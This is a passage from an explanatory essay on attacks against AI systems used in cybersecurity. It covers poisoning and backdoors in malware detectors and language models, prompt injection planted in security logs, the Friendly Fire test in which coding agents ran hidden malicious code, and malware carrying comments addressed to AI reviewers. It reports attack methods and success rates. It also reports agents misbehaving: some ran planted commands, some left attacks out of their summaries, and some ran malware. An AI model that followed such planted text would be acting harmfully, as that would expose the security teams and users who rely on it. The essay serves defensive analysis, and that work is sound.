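
The filter missed nearly all the files with the blended trigger, but that trigger hid only about one in six malicious programs. An attacker under these limits has to accept a weaker attack to avoid the filter. This trade-off may not be permanent, because a blended trigger worked very well against the neural network when the attacker could change any feature. The filter's success also depended on the defenders guessing correctly that the attacker would use the most important features. When they ran it on all the features, it found only about 1% of the poisoned files.

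### How much poison a language model needs

Language models learn from far more data than malware detectors do, much of it from the public web. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor was nearly constant across the model sizes they tested (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

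The trigger in that experiment made the models produce gibberish, which a security team would notice at once. In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data. This second backdoor is closer to what an attacker would need in a SOC, where the agent would have to close a real alert while seeming to work normally. The researchers did not test a backdoor of that kind, and their models were small by the standards of late 2026.

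The EMBER experiments cannot settle whether malware detectors behave the same way, because the researchers varied the amount of poison but kept the size of the training set fixed. The answer matters because vendors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, according to Severi and colleagues. An attacker who had to poison 1% of 100 million files would need to upload a million, which somebody might notice, but 6,000 might be enough if the number of poisoned files matters rather than the percentage. The result for language models is at least a reason not to assume that a large dataset gives protection.

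The more recent *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identifies a limit on how well attackers can hide a trigger rule that they plant only through the labels of poisoned examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn any rule the model learned from them. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, as a signature check would be, the model cannot learn it either and the attack fails. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

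In practice, the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, but has none if the attack has not been detected. Kaneko treats getting those examples as a separate problem, which the proof does not solve. The proof also appears not to cover the attack on malware detectors, because that attack uses only correct labels.

### Three safeguards

Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi were thinking of backdoors when they argued for relying on AI rather than trusting it. They propose developing systems in-house, training them adversarially and constantly comparing each one with a clone. They consider all three safeguards essential for systems that protect critical national infrastructure, but accept that they may be too expensive for ordinary commercial products.

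In-house development means that reliable suppliers build their own models, without outside training services, and collect and check the training data themselves. This removes the outside trainer in the loan example, but the operator of a power station still buys the detector from a supplier and has to trust the supplier and its staff to be honest. Collecting and checking the data matters most, since the poisoning experiments worked against a vendor that trains its own models. It is also the expensive part, because harmless software is so varied that vendors turn to public uploads to cover it.

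Adversarial training helps with weaknesses that the trainer can find, and a planted backdoor may not be one of them. Goldwasser and colleagues consider an ideal training method whose models nobody can fool with small changes to the input. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in such a model, the result looks exactly like the robust version, yet every input has a nearby variant that fools it. Further training by the buyer may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rebuild any neural network, at similar size and with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers and gradient descent, the standard training method, never changes it. Backdoors planted by ordinary data poisoning seem less durable. When Souly and colleagues kept training a model on clean text, a backdoor that made it switch from English to German slowly weakened.

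For the third and most specific safeguard, Taddeo and colleagues want the supplier to run a clone of the system under controlled conditions and stage regular attacks on it to establish how it normally behaves. The supplier then continuously compares the deployed system with the clone, and a divergence raises an alert. Taddeo and colleagues suggest that the alert threshold could be as low as zero for systems that meet the other two requirements.

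Write f for the deployed detector and c for the clone, and suppose that f already had a backdoor when the supplier copied it. If both then receive the same file x,

c(x) = f(x) for every x,

including files with the trigger. Both detectors pass the malware as harmless, and the comparison shows perfect agreement. The staged attacks would reveal the backdoor only if one of them happened to contain the trigger. With a signature backdoor, the testers would have to forge a signature.

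The supplier might instead keep live files away from the clone and compare only general patterns of behaviour. Only the deployed detector would then receive a triggered file. But "harmless" is a detector's most common verdict, and one more among 100,000 would not noticeably change any average.

The clone is more useful against tampering that happens after it is made. If the supplier makes the clone in January and an intruder replaces the deployed model in March, the first triggered file can produce different verdicts from the clone and the deployed model, provided that both receive it. For a model that stays fixed after delivery, though, the supplier can more easily compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the deployed model with that of the original and discover the replacement before anyone uses the trigger.

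A detector that keeps learning is harder to check, because its weights are supposed to change. If the clone learns from the same live data, it learns from the same poisoned examples. If the supplier freezes the clone, normal learning will make the detector diverge from it, and a zero threshold will cause constant alarms. A frozen clone could still help investigators spot gradual poisoning if they tolerate some divergence and investigate anything beyond that. In every case, comparison with the clone can reveal only changes made since it was copied, so its value depends on independent evidence that the system was clean at that time.

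### Defences that do not require finding the backdoor

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove backdoors without detecting them, which it compares to washing hands without first checking them for germs. Its first example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u, then y − u, and then the sum of the two results, which cancels out u. All three steps are right about 0.85³ ≈ 61% of the time, so the user can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common answer. An attacker who has rigged the answer to x + y gains nothing, because the user never asks the program for it directly.

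The method works when the right answer at one point follows from the right answers at other, random-looking points. The researchers proved that versions of it work when the true labels are close to certain simple functions, such as linear functions, polynomials and shallow decision trees. The true labels in malware detection are not obviously close to any such function, and the researchers describe their evidence as preliminary.

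Averaging a model's answers over several noisy copies of the input works only against small changes, like the certified defences described earlier. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a larger change. Someone who controls the training can also corrupt the model's answers for all inputs close to a chosen one, so that the average is wrong as well.

Controlling the origin of data works earlier in the process. Provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from and who could have written it. A vendor with good records can limit how many training files come from unknown uploaders, and can retrain without a source that turns out to be hostile. Because of how the second backdoor works, the records would have to cover random numbers as well as files. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate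 them jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest. The trainer would then prove mathematically that it had followed the agreed procedure. That could work for a client who is only renting computing power. It is much harder when the client is also paying for the trainer's expertise, because there is no agreed procedure to check against.

The remaining option is to use detectors of different origin. If one supplier's detector has a backdoor and another supplier built its own from unrelated data, the second detector should not have learned to treat the trigger as a sign of harmlessness, so it provides an independent comparison that a clone cannot. But using two suppliers does not guarantee this independence. Severi and colleagues designed a trigger by studying a neural network, then used it to poison 1% of the training data of a detector based on decision trees. That detector's accuracy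 on triggered malware fell by about 82%. Two suppliers that take training data from the same upload platform could therefore acquire the same backdoor, even if their models are very different.

Independent detectors also disagree when neither has a backdoor. In the EMBER experiments, the clean decision trees wrongly flagged 1.12% of harmless files and the clean neural network 0.67%. If their errors were independent, 100,000 harmless files would produce nearly 1,800 disagreements, and a file that exploited a backdoor would add only one more. An operator can block everything that either detector flags and accept the false alarms, or pay analysts to examine each disagreement. If the operator instead lets a file through whenever one detector approves it, an attacker needs a backdoor in only one of them.

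## Assistants that read logs written by the attacker

Planting a backdoor requires access to a model's training data or to the people who train it. Misleading a language model that reads logs can require much less access, because anyone who can send a request to a company's website can write text into the company's logs.

When someone opens a page, the web server records the time, the visitor's network address, the requested page address and the name of the visitor's browser. The browser supplies its own name, so an attacker's program can put any text there. Similarly, a login server may store whatever username someone typed in a failed attempt. Servers keep these details because investigators need them. A language model that triages alerts or writes summaries then reads the attacker's text along with everything else.

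Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, argue that logs are different from other documents a model might read. An attacker's traffic enters the logs automatically, and a SOC keeps logs because some of them record attacks. By comparison, a job candidate who hides an instruction in a CV still has to get the CV in front of the model, and most candidates are honest. A single web request can contain both an attempt to steal a database and a note claiming that the security team has approved it.

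An attacker's note may take effect long after it reaches the logs. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this passive prompt injection, because the text stays in storage until an analyst asks the model a question that retrieves it.

### Which planted text worked

Pandey and Bhujang tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For each task they generated 200 artificial log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks such as SQL injection or logins with stolen passwords. They planted text in one field of every malicious entry, always a field that a real attacker could fill in from outside. They assumed that the attacker has no password and no access to the company's network, and knows that a language model will read the logs but doesn't know what the model's prompt contains.

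The model had to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The researchers combined these three tasks with four kinds of planted text and four levels of defence, which made 48 conditions.

Blunt commands to disregard earlier instructions never got an attack classified as harmless, even without defences. Pandey and Bhujang point out that such commands are a well-known target of safety training. Text made to look like encoded data also failed in every condition. But when the planted text was written as if it came from the SOC's own staff, the undefended model classified 82 of 120 attacks (68%) as harmless. Text that imitated the formatting of the log and of an official conclusion affected classification less but distorted 96% of the summaries.

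The first defence put tags around each field and added a notice to the model that the contents were untrusted data. The second also filtered out suspicious phrases. The third kept the tags but replaced the filter with a fixed set of permitted answers. The table shows how often the two effective kinds of text succeeded. The main results have a margin of error of roughly 7 to 9 percentage points.

| Task and planted text | No defence | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed answers |
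|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, imitated formatting | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, imitated formatting | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation, imitated formatting | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Averaged over all three tasks and all four kinds of text, the attacker's success rate fell from 26.6% without defences to 11.8% with fixed answers, the strongest defence by this measure. However, two of the four kinds rarely or never worked, so an attacker has no reason to keep using them. If the attacker uses the most effective text for each task, the average success rate is about 68% without defences and 30% with fixed answers.

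For classification, adding fixed answers to the tags raised the success rate of false authority from 15% to 33%. Pandey and Bhujang suspect that when the model has few answers to choose from, deferring to a supposed superior more often leads it to choose "harmless". A SOC that picked its defence by the overall average would therefore get the worst of the three defences for classification.

### Summaries that leave the attack out

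A classifier has to produce a label, and somebody can compare that label with the truth. A summary can go wrong simply by leaving something out. When imitated formatting distorted 96% of the summaries, the share that explicitly labelled the attack as harmless was 0%, at least after rounding. Usually the model omitted the attack, described it in milder terms or concluded that nobody needed to act. In one example, the log entry had unmistakable signs of SQL injection and the summary described routine application traffic. (That summary did include the word "benign", so the label was rare rather than absent.)

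Suppose a SOC tries to catch manipulated summaries of known attacks by searching for the word "benign". About 115 of the 120 summaries would be wrong, but the search would find almost none of them because their main problem is what they omit. A person who reads the summary without opening the log would have the same difficulty.

A better check would start from the log. A simple program can require the summary to mention any match from an ordinary detection rule, though this covers only attacks that another tool has recognised. Pandey and Bhujang propose a related check, which requires the model to cite the specific fields that support any verdict that activity is harmless. This covers more attacks, but an attacker may have written the cited fields.

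The researchers do not explain how they decided that a description was too mild, which weakens the 96% figure. Still, harsh scoring alone is unlikely to explain the result. The planted text that looked like encoded data distorted 0% of the summaries under every defence, so the model evidently could report these attacks when the planted text had no effect on it.

### Larger tests and real investigations

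Karanjai and colleagues used a larger set of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained planted text. They tested three production language models against attackers who wanted to hide their activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. On average, 83.4% of the attacks succeeded. Combining input filters, a more careful prompt and checks on the output reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% still succeeded.

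The importance of that 8.4% success rate depends on how many entries the attacker has to hide. If an intrusion leaves ten malicious entries and the model judges each one separately, the chance of hiding all ten is 0.084^10, or practically zero, assuming the attempts are independent. Each failure also leaves the SOC with a record of the attack and of the attempt to excuse it. The attacker would do much better with a single piece of text that changes how the model reads a whole batch of entries.

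Success rates also vary widely between experiments. In the Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, a simulated attacker planted text in a network security log to mislead an AI summariser. The attack succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%) across five open models and nine test conditions. Karanjai and colleagues found a success rate of 83.4%, but the two teams attacked different systems, so their results don't establish which rate is closer to the risk in a real SOC.

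The attacker has more room to write after breaking in. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference in 2026, Nakajima imagined an intruder who already controls a Windows computer. An investigator sends an AI agent to examine the computer with Velociraptor, a tool for collecting forensic evidence. The intruder has planted text in the settings that the agent will collect, to try to make it report that it found no threat.

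Nakajima ran 800 trials using four models and four ways of wording the analyst's request. The attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, and much of the variation came from the wording. When the analyst specified the steps and required a strict format for the findings, the attack failed every time on three models and succeeded 12% of the time on the fourth. When the analyst asked for a brief review, it succeeded 75.5% of the time on average across the four models. On Qwen3-235B, the success rate went from 0% to 100% with the same planted text.

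Fixed formats did much better here than in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment. One possible reason is that Nakajima planted an instruction to write a particular reassuring sentence, which had no obvious place in the strict format. The defence might work less well against an attacker who expected the format and targeted the values inside it, but asking more precisely takes an analyst almost no extra effort.

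Nakajima also found that limiting the agent's permissions would stop an intruder from using it to attack other computers, but not from hiding evidence or directing suspicion at a harmless program. Those two only require the agent to reach a wrong conclusion, which it can do without special permissions.

All these logs and computers were set up for experiments. A real SIEM may shorten, rewrite or drop fields, and Pandey and Bhujang acknowledge that this could help or hurt the attacker. In *Poisoning the SOC*, presented at DEF CON 34, Seymour of Salesforce described a test on a real enterprise's pipeline. Seymour catalogued the attacker-written fields that reach a production SIEM, then tested whether text in each one reached and influenced the agents that use it. According to the abstract, the practical consequences include hidden detections, decoy investigations and agents that can no longer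 reach any conclusion. The abstract gives no success rates, so the best numbers still come from artificial set-ups.

Some criminals already write text aimed at AI readers. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes phishing emails padded with a sportswear newsletter or an entire romance novel, in type too small for people to see. As in the Cylance trick, the harmless text is meant to outweigh the malicious part. Sublime Security, an email security firm, counted a few dozen such emails in one week but saw none of them work. Other criminals try to shut down AI malware analysis altogether. In June 2026, researchers at the firm Socket found requests for help with nuclear and biological weapons planted for this purpose, according to The Indian Express' *What is context bombing*.

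### Do newer models resist?

Pandey and Bhujang used gpt-4o-mini, which is weak by current standards. In *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark of prompt injection against agents, it had one of the highest failure rates, at 33.8%, compared with 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer or larger models did not always do better. GPT-5 failed 26.3% of the time and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano 8.4%, although GPT-5 did not face every attack. *LivePI* (2026) reported a similar spread in failure rates in May, from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who could not control a model could still make it less useful. In *INFUSE*, Haiku completed 75.0% of its tasks without an attack and 52.6% under attack.

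Anthropic's Opus 5 did much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a general benchmark in which a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time and 15 attempts 2.0%, compared with 20.0% for 15 attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test of browser agents, attackers failed in all 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A September review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports further improvement in Anthropic's next models.

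An attacker who writes to logs may get more than 15 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance, the total after 15 would be

1 − 0.998^15 ≈ 3.0%

The measured 2.0% is lower, perhaps because most of the successes come from a few scenarios and repeated attempts help little in the others. The risk from a thousand attempts therefore can't be calculated from the figure for one, nor can it be assumed to stay at 2%.

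None of these benchmarks covers security logs. The closest test is *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), which planted commands in cloud logs and had eight models investigate faults with tools that could run commands. Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Sonnet also recognised the planted text as an attack in 115 of 160 trials.

Yet in 31 of the 160 trials, Sonnet ran a different command that Shah's rules classed as dangerous. It ran no such commands in 50 trials with harmless logs. Shah concludes that the planted text influenced how Sonnet itself chose to investigate and repair the fault. The classification rules were crude, so some of those commands may have been reasonable. But a test that checked only whether Sonnet ran the planted commands would have recorded no failures.

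### Why data and instructions run together

A language model processes instructions and data as a single sequence of text, and a label such as "the following is untrusted data" is part of that sequence. The label makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the data but cannot rule it out.

David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can only make a language model's confusion rarer and less harmful, and that an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may have to do without the model.

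Models can confuse data with instructions even when nobody is attacking. In Shah's tests, Llama 3.3 70B ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs. These logs included reports of resolved incidents, with the repair steps that someone had already carried out.

Logs can be screened for planted instructions before the model reads them, but attackers can get past the filters. David C advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. In Shah's test of commercial filters that use AI, Microsoft's caught one of 32 planted texts and Google's caught none. Both recognised the same texts when Shah presented them outside a log, so the surrounding timestamps and error messages seem to have hidden them. Karanjai and colleagues got past filters that examine one entry at a time by splitting the planted text over several entries,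 which the model then read together. This worked 76.4% of the time.

Better training is a more promising answer. Developers train models to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, and the user's above text that comes from tools, although wal.sh's *Tainted Data in LLM Pipelines* notes that this ranking carries no formal guarantee. Pandey and Bhujang's results show how much training can achieve. Their simulated analyst, calibrated to earlier research, predicted that blunt commands would hide 92% of attacks from an undefended classifier, but the commands hid 0% from the real model. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. A SOC might reasonably accept a failure rate this low if nobody would otherwise read the alert.

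The counterargument is that attackers adapt to the training. Blunt commands, the best-known kind of prompt injection, failed on gpt-4o-mini, but false authority and imitated formatting still worked. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Other researchers design systems that limit the damage. In CaMeL, which wal.sh attributes to Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a privileged model plans the work. Another model reads the untrusted data, but its output cannot change the plan. An ordinary program carries out the plan and enforces rules about how each piece of data may be used. A planted command to delete a file would have no effect unless the plan already included deletion.

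David C favours a simpler rule, under which a model that reads someone's text drops to that person's privileges. In a SOC, an assistant that had just read a request from a stranger on the internet could no longer close the alert, because the stranger could not close it. This would be safe, but it would stop the assistant from closing the large share of alerts that contain text from strangers.

These designs protect actions much better than conclusions. If the plan is to read a log entry and report whether it shows an attack, text planted in the entry can make the report wrong without changing the plan, even though the program carries out every step correctly.

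Resistance to commands may also be a poor guide to resistance to falsehoods. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, had five models prepare industrial documents such as chemical hazard summaries and inspection reports. A Claude Sonnet model never obeyed planted commands to override its instructions, and it rarely obeyed requests to omit information (5%) or leak it (2%). But when the planted text asked it to change a fact, it did so 45% of the time. Watson and colleagues suggest that such a request looks like an ordinary correction. In half of the trials the request was in the prompt itself, which an attacker who can only write to a log cannot change, so the rate for logs is probably lower. Every trial also used instructions, which a better-trained model might learn to refuse.

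### False evidence

Even if training or design stopped models from ever treating text in a log as an instruction, a model would still have to decide what the log shows when the attacker has written part of it.

*AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when someone adds misleading material to an agent's surroundings. Some of the traps contain instructions, as in prompt injection. Others are only false evidence, such as a fake result or a page that leads nowhere. The researchers used hacking puzzles in which an agent has to find a weakness in a website and recover a secret code. Recovering the code was a clear measure of success, and the researchers could run each puzzle with and without a trap while keeping the weakness, solution and code the same.

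Six models tried 11 puzzles without traps and succeeded in 41% of attempts. The researchers then tested the three strongest models that they could run on their own machines against 14 traps, one at a time. They reported the results for the five puzzles that the models solved most often, since a trap cannot cause an agent to fail a puzzle it would have failed anyway.

Fake confirmations come closest to pure false evidence. DeepSeek-V4 Flash solved one puzzle in all five attempts without a trap, but in only two of five when a page falsely appeared to confirm a result. Gemma-4 31B still solved another puzzle in all five attempts with the same kind of page, but it took 39 more turns than its usual ten or so and used about seven times as much reasoning.

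DeepSeek's drop from five successes to two could be luck. If three of the ten attempts were going to fail regardless of the trap, all three would be among the five with the trap one time in 12. DeepSeek also solved this puzzle less often under nearly every other trap, which makes luck less likely, though all those comparisons use the same five clean attempts. There is stronger evidence that traps cause delays. Among attempts that still succeeded, traps typically added about 20 turns, and the median effort rose for every model.

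The most damaging traps were designed to draw the agent towards a false goal or a tempting dead end, partly with text that told it where to look. GPT-OSS 120B lost between half and two-thirds of its successes to them. GPT-5 also lost some, but the researchers tested it only on traps of this sort, to save money, so its result is little guide to how it would handle evidence without instructions.

All three main models often followed the bait, and they differed mainly in how well they recovered. DeepSeek followed it in 57% of its runs with traps and succeeded about as often afterwards (87%) as when it didn't follow it (85%). GPT-OSS succeeded in 65% of runs when it didn't follow the bait but in only 28% when it did. It typically spent about 14 steps on false pages, compared with four for the others.

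Unlike a SOC agent, these agents could submit a code to a checking service and learn at once whether it was right, so a fake code could waste their time but could not pass as a solution. A SOC has no such way to check whether a closed alert was really harmless. A delay can also help an intruder, who may need only another hour. However, a SOC can warn its agent that someone might try to mislead it, and these agents had no such warning. Golinelli and colleagues do not claim that their figures apply to real security work. As an example of the same danger, they mention a forged log entry that records a problem as already fixed, but they did not test it.

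A calculation shows why such an entry could mislead even a model that reasons perfectly. Suppose that an alert has two possible explanations, an attack still in progress or a problem that the team has already repaired. A log entry says that the repair is complete. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after reading the entry are

odds(attack | entry) = odds(attack) × P(entry | attack) / P(entry | repair).

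Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, 80% of real repairs produce such an entry, and it appears by mistake in 1% of attacks. The odds of a continuing attack are then 0.01 / 0.80, or 1 to 80, and closing the alert looks sensible. But if outsiders can write the entry and do so in half of all attacks, the odds become 0.50 / 0.80, a 38% chance that the attack is still going on. The entry contains the same words and no instruction in either case, so the right conclusion depends on who could have written it.

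That information has to come from provenance records, since a better ability to ignore commands does not supply it. Pandey and Bhujang recommend keeping such records attached to the data as it moves through the system, as do Golinelli and colleagues, though neither team tested a full version of the idea. The SOC could let the assistant close an alert about a web request only on the basis of details that the server itself produced, such as how it responded and how much data it sent. A stranger on the internet can influence those details but cannot write them directly. Nakajima's intruder, however, has full control of a computer and can forge any record kept on it, so the evidence has to come from another machine, such as a firewall that recorded the data leaving.

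## Code reviewers that run the malicious code: the Friendly Fire test

Coding agents run programs as well as read text, so an attacker who misleads one may be able to take over the computer it works on. Two researchers demonstrated this in July 2026 with agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked the agents to check altered software for security problems, and the agents ran the malicious program hidden in it.

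Companies need such checks because most software relies on open-source libraries, collections of ready-made code that anyone can use. An attacker who takes over a popular library can reach everyone who installs the next update. In March 2026, a group linked to North Korea did this to axios, a library with more than 100 million downloads a week, according to AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* (2026). Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can read a whole library, run tests on it and report what they find, and both companies promote them for this kind of work.

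### What the researchers did

Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf ran the test, called Friendly Fire, for the AI Now Institute (2026), a group that researches AI policy. They copied a Python library for looking up map coordinates and added a malicious program and text that looked like routine project documentation. Then they asked each agent, in one ordinary sentence, to test the library's security. The agent read the added text, concluded that running the program was part of the job, and ran it.

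Both agents ran in an optional mode, called auto-mode in Claude Code and auto-review in Codex. In this mode, a classifier approves the commands it labels safe, and the user decides only on the rest. The researchers otherwise used a standard installation.

The Friendly Fire attack, written for Claude Sonnet 4.6, also worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In some runs Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files did not belong to the original library, and in others Opus 4.8 noticed an inconsistency in the malicious program, but both models still ran the program.

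Milanov and Khlaaf report repeating the attack successfully many times, but they do not give the number of attempts or failures. The test shows that the attack is possible and repeatable, but not how often it would work. Opus 4.8's low failure rate in the benchmark described earlier does not contradict this, because they designed their attack around how Claude Code behaves. Anyone can install Claude Code and practice attacks on it in private, as Skylight did with Cylance.

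The researchers did not try to gain further privileges or reach other computers once their program had run, and they removed the harmful part from the version they published. A real attacker would probably go further, since a program that runs with a developer's permissions can often read the passwords and access keys stored on the machine.

### Why the user would not have noticed

No warning appeared, and neither agent asked for approval. Earlier attacks on Claude Code had used files that configure the agent. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder that contains such files, but it doesn't ask about ordinary documentation. A user watching the agent would have seen it run what seemed to be a security tool, as they had asked.

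The researchers also asked two of the models, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, whether they saw any prompt injection in the library, and both answered no. The AI Now Institute acknowledges that the answer can depend on the model, the context and the wording of the question. Another user might therefore have gotten a correct answer, but most users would have no reason to ask.

Using a second company's model to check the first may not help either. GPT-5.5 ran a program that the researchers had disguised for Claude, then failed to find the text that had led it to run the program. A developer who used Codex to double-check Claude Code's work could have had the program run twice and received two reassuring answers. The models came from different companies, but their errors were not independent, as was also the case with the malware detectors that Severi and colleagues poisoned.

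In one respect, reviewing the library was more dangerous than not reviewing it. The library's own code never used the malicious program, so a developer who installed the library without reviewing it would not have run the program. Skipping review is not generally safer, however, because an attacker who can add a program to a library can usually also make the library run it, and many real attacks do so as soon as someone installs the package. The attack used in Friendly Fire is most useful against careful organisations that inspect a library before they install it.

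Some of those organisations have automated the inspection. When a library update comes out, their systems download it and could have an agent review it before any developer sees it. The AI Now Institute points out that this arrangement, meant to catch tampered updates, would trigger the attack with nobody watching.

### AI Now's case against using agents for defence

The AI Now Institute concludes that agents are not fit for safety-critical and national security work, and advises organisations not to use them in cyber defence or critical infrastructure. It directs this advice mainly at governments, including the US government, which had promoted AI defences in an executive order the month before.

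As the previous section explained, a language model processes data and instructions as one text. AI Now expects no new model to fix this, and its main evidence is that the same attack worked unchanged on three more models. A code reviewer also has to read code from strangers, and it is far more useful if it can run commands. An attacker needs the reviewer to have both abilities. A company can remove one of them, but then the agent does less of the work it was bought for.

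AI Now thinks that limiting an agent's autonomy will reduce the risk but not eliminate it. One common limit is a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program away from the rest of the computer. Sandboxes have flaws, including two in Claude Code's that became public in 2026, and an attacker who can already run code inside a sandbox is well placed to look for more flaws. The other limit is to have a person approve every command. Someone then has to sit with the agent all day, which removes much of the benefit of automation, and people who approve hundreds of harmless requests tend to stop reading them. Staff without security training might not recognise the attack even if they read every request carefully.

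AI Now advises against using even agents that cannot run anything, if they read untrusted data and their output informs security decisions. Taken literally, this advice would rule out nearly every assistant that triages alerts in a SOC.

AI Now's case is weakest on what defenders would lose by giving up AI. AI Now describes the dangers of attackers using AI as unproven, and therefore sees little reason to accept the risks of AI defence. But AWS, Amazon's cloud division, reported the same month that attackers use AI to write thousands of lines of convincing code and documentation around a backdoor, and to vary each copy so that no signature matches them all. Human reviewers cannot read malicious code as fast as AI can produce it, so much of it will go unread if defenders give up AI.

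### Replies to AI Now

AI Now told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack, although their disclosure policies don't cover it. Neither company seems to have responded publicly when the news broke, and neither had replied to a request for comment when ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* appeared.

Others have pointed out that the attack needs an optional mode. Vaughan (2026), in *The Friendly Fire Exploit*, argues that Codex's default settings block it. This narrows the finding, but Anthropic and OpenAI offer these modes to people who want to start a long task and leave it unattended, as a safer alternative to letting an agent run anything. A company with thousands of library updates to review has a strong reason to switch them on.

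Sandboxes also deserve more credit than AI Now gives them. According to The Hacker News (2026), the malicious program in the tested setup ran directly on the user's machine. Text that misleads one model may also mislead another, but the attacker would have needed a second, unrelated flaw to escape a sandbox.

However, a sandbox limits only what the agent can do. If the agent runs the malicious program harmlessly in a sandbox but still reports that the library is safe, the company will install the library on its real systems. A separate program could help prevent this by monitoring the sandbox and reporting suspicious activity, such as an attempt to contact an unknown server. That evidence would not depend on the agent's judgement, though malware can avoid doing anything harmful when it detects that someone is testing it.

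In a cruder attempt in May 2026, the maintainer of a Java testing library added an instruction that told coding agents to delete the user's tests and code. Claude Code detected it and stopped, but some other agents did not. Blunt commands also failed in Pandey and Bhujang's logs. It is much harder to train a model to reject advice that would be sensible in a legitimate project.

Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, an AI provenance company, agrees with AI Now that a model update cannot fix the problem but rejects the broader conclusion. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Mahammadli blames one common design, in which a single process reads untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, protected only by a classifier. On this view, companies should separate those powers. For instance, one agent could read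 the library on a machine that holds no secrets and have no way to run anything elsewhere.

This seems the better reading of what Friendly Fire shows about actions. Milanov and Khlaaf showed that the combination is dangerous, but they did not test an agent without access to secrets, compare agents with human reviewers or older scanners, or measure the benefits. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Patch the Planet use these agents to find and repair flaws in widely used software, which stops attackers from exploiting those flaws. AI Now's objection to relying on an agent's conclusions is harder to answer, because separating an agent's powers does not make its report true if it has been deceived.

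A company cannot rule out malicious code by accepting only libraries whose provenance records show a trusted source. In May 2026, attackers got malicious code running inside the automated system that publishes TanStack, a popular set of web development libraries. They released 84 malicious files in six minutes, all with valid provenance certificates, according to Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026). The certificates correctly recorded where the files came from but could not show that an attacker had been in control there.

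### Malware written for AI reviewers

The Hacker News knew of no use of Friendly Fire outside the laboratory, but attackers have used other text aimed at AI reviewers since at least January 2025. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 malware samples containing such text, which Cisco's threat researchers collected up to July 2026. The earliest is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It includes a comment, which has no effect when the script runs, telling AI tools that the script is harmless. Over the next 15 months, at least four other attackers copied the comment word for word into their own scripts.

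The first widely known attempt failed. In June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal, a site that scans files with many antivirus engines. The program contained a command for any AI model to drop its instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 both ignored the command and continued their analysis. The program seemed half finished, so it may have been only an experiment.

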